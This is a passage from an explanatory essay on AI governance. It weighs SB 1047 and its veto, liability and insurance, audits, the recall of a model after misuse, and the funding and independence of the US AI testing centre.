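Under a law of this kind, a company could publish an honest report that its model is very good at attacking hospitals and release the model the same day. The report would still be useful because hospitals could prepare, journalists could ask questions, and prosecutors could punish false statements. But the protection depends on how other people respond, which may take months.

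California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but it did not become law. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would still have judged the risk themselves, without needing anyone's permission to release a model, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they judged it wrongly.

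Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model, and a supporter of gating can accept that argument.

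### Liability, audits and recall

Other policies could restrain developers without giving anyone the power to refuse a release. One is liability, which makes developers pay for the harm their models cause. If Larkfield had to pay for all the damage in the earlier example, its expected loss would rise from $30 million to $300 million. That is more than the $50 million it would earn, so it would keep Wren off the market without any official telling it to. Liability also uses the developer's own knowledge and doesn't restrict harmless models.

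However, if Larkfield is worth only $3 billion, it cannot pay more than that, no matter how strict the law is. Its expected loss stays at 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million, and releasing Wren is still profitable. The law could require Larkfield to carry insurance for $10 billion. A fair premium would then be about $100 million a year, enough to change its decision. This works only if an insurer can estimate the risk and has the money to pay. No insurer could cover a pandemic that killed millions, and compensation could not undo the deaths.

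Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to their loss. That may be possible if the developer kept records of the attacker's requests, but it is much harder if the attacker used a private copy of an open-weight model or several models together.

Audits can show whether a developer ran its tests properly and expose dangers it would prefer to hide. But they don't stop a release by themselves, and the auditor may not be fully independent. Sexton warns that auditors could become a rubber stamp if they are paid by the companies they examine, as they would be under the FRONTIER Act. Developers can also restrict what outside evaluators see or stop using them, according to an Associated Press report published in Spanish by América TeVé. An audit is therefore more useful as evidence for someone who can act on it.

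The Fable order shows that a recall can be fast but incomplete. Anthropic cut off its users less than five hours after the letter arrived, but Fable had already been public for three days, and the recall could not take back any attack programs written with it. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to find and fix flaws.

Liability, audits and recalls all work well for harms that are limited and repairable. If a model deletes a company's records, the developer can compensate the company, an auditor can find the fault, and a recall can prevent further deletions. These policies are much weaker when the harm is irreversible, because liability and recalls take effect only after something has gone wrong, and an audit helps only if someone has the power to act on its findings. They can still support a gate. For example, the prospect of paying damages gives a developer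 a reason to provide honest evidence.

### Whether the government can do the testing

A public authority needs people who can test frontier models, but the main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is small. Sexton puts its annual budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press report gives $10 million. The lower figure may be the yearly allocation and the higher one may include other funds, but neither source gives a breakdown. Both figures are far below the $100 million a year that Sexton recommends. The Associated Press reports that the centre's British counterpart receives roughly $80 million, about eight times the $10 million it gives for the American centre.

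The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. It hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The government has renamed the centre CAISSI, to include the word "superintelligence", but this does not increase the number of models it can examine at once.

The centre's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre could gain funding and still lose the freedom to publish unwelcome results.

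De Mooy relays reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing assessments. If the centre now concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the White House overruled it, the public might never find out. To make a secret override harder, Congress could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish the outcome of each review, even if the technical details stayed confidential.
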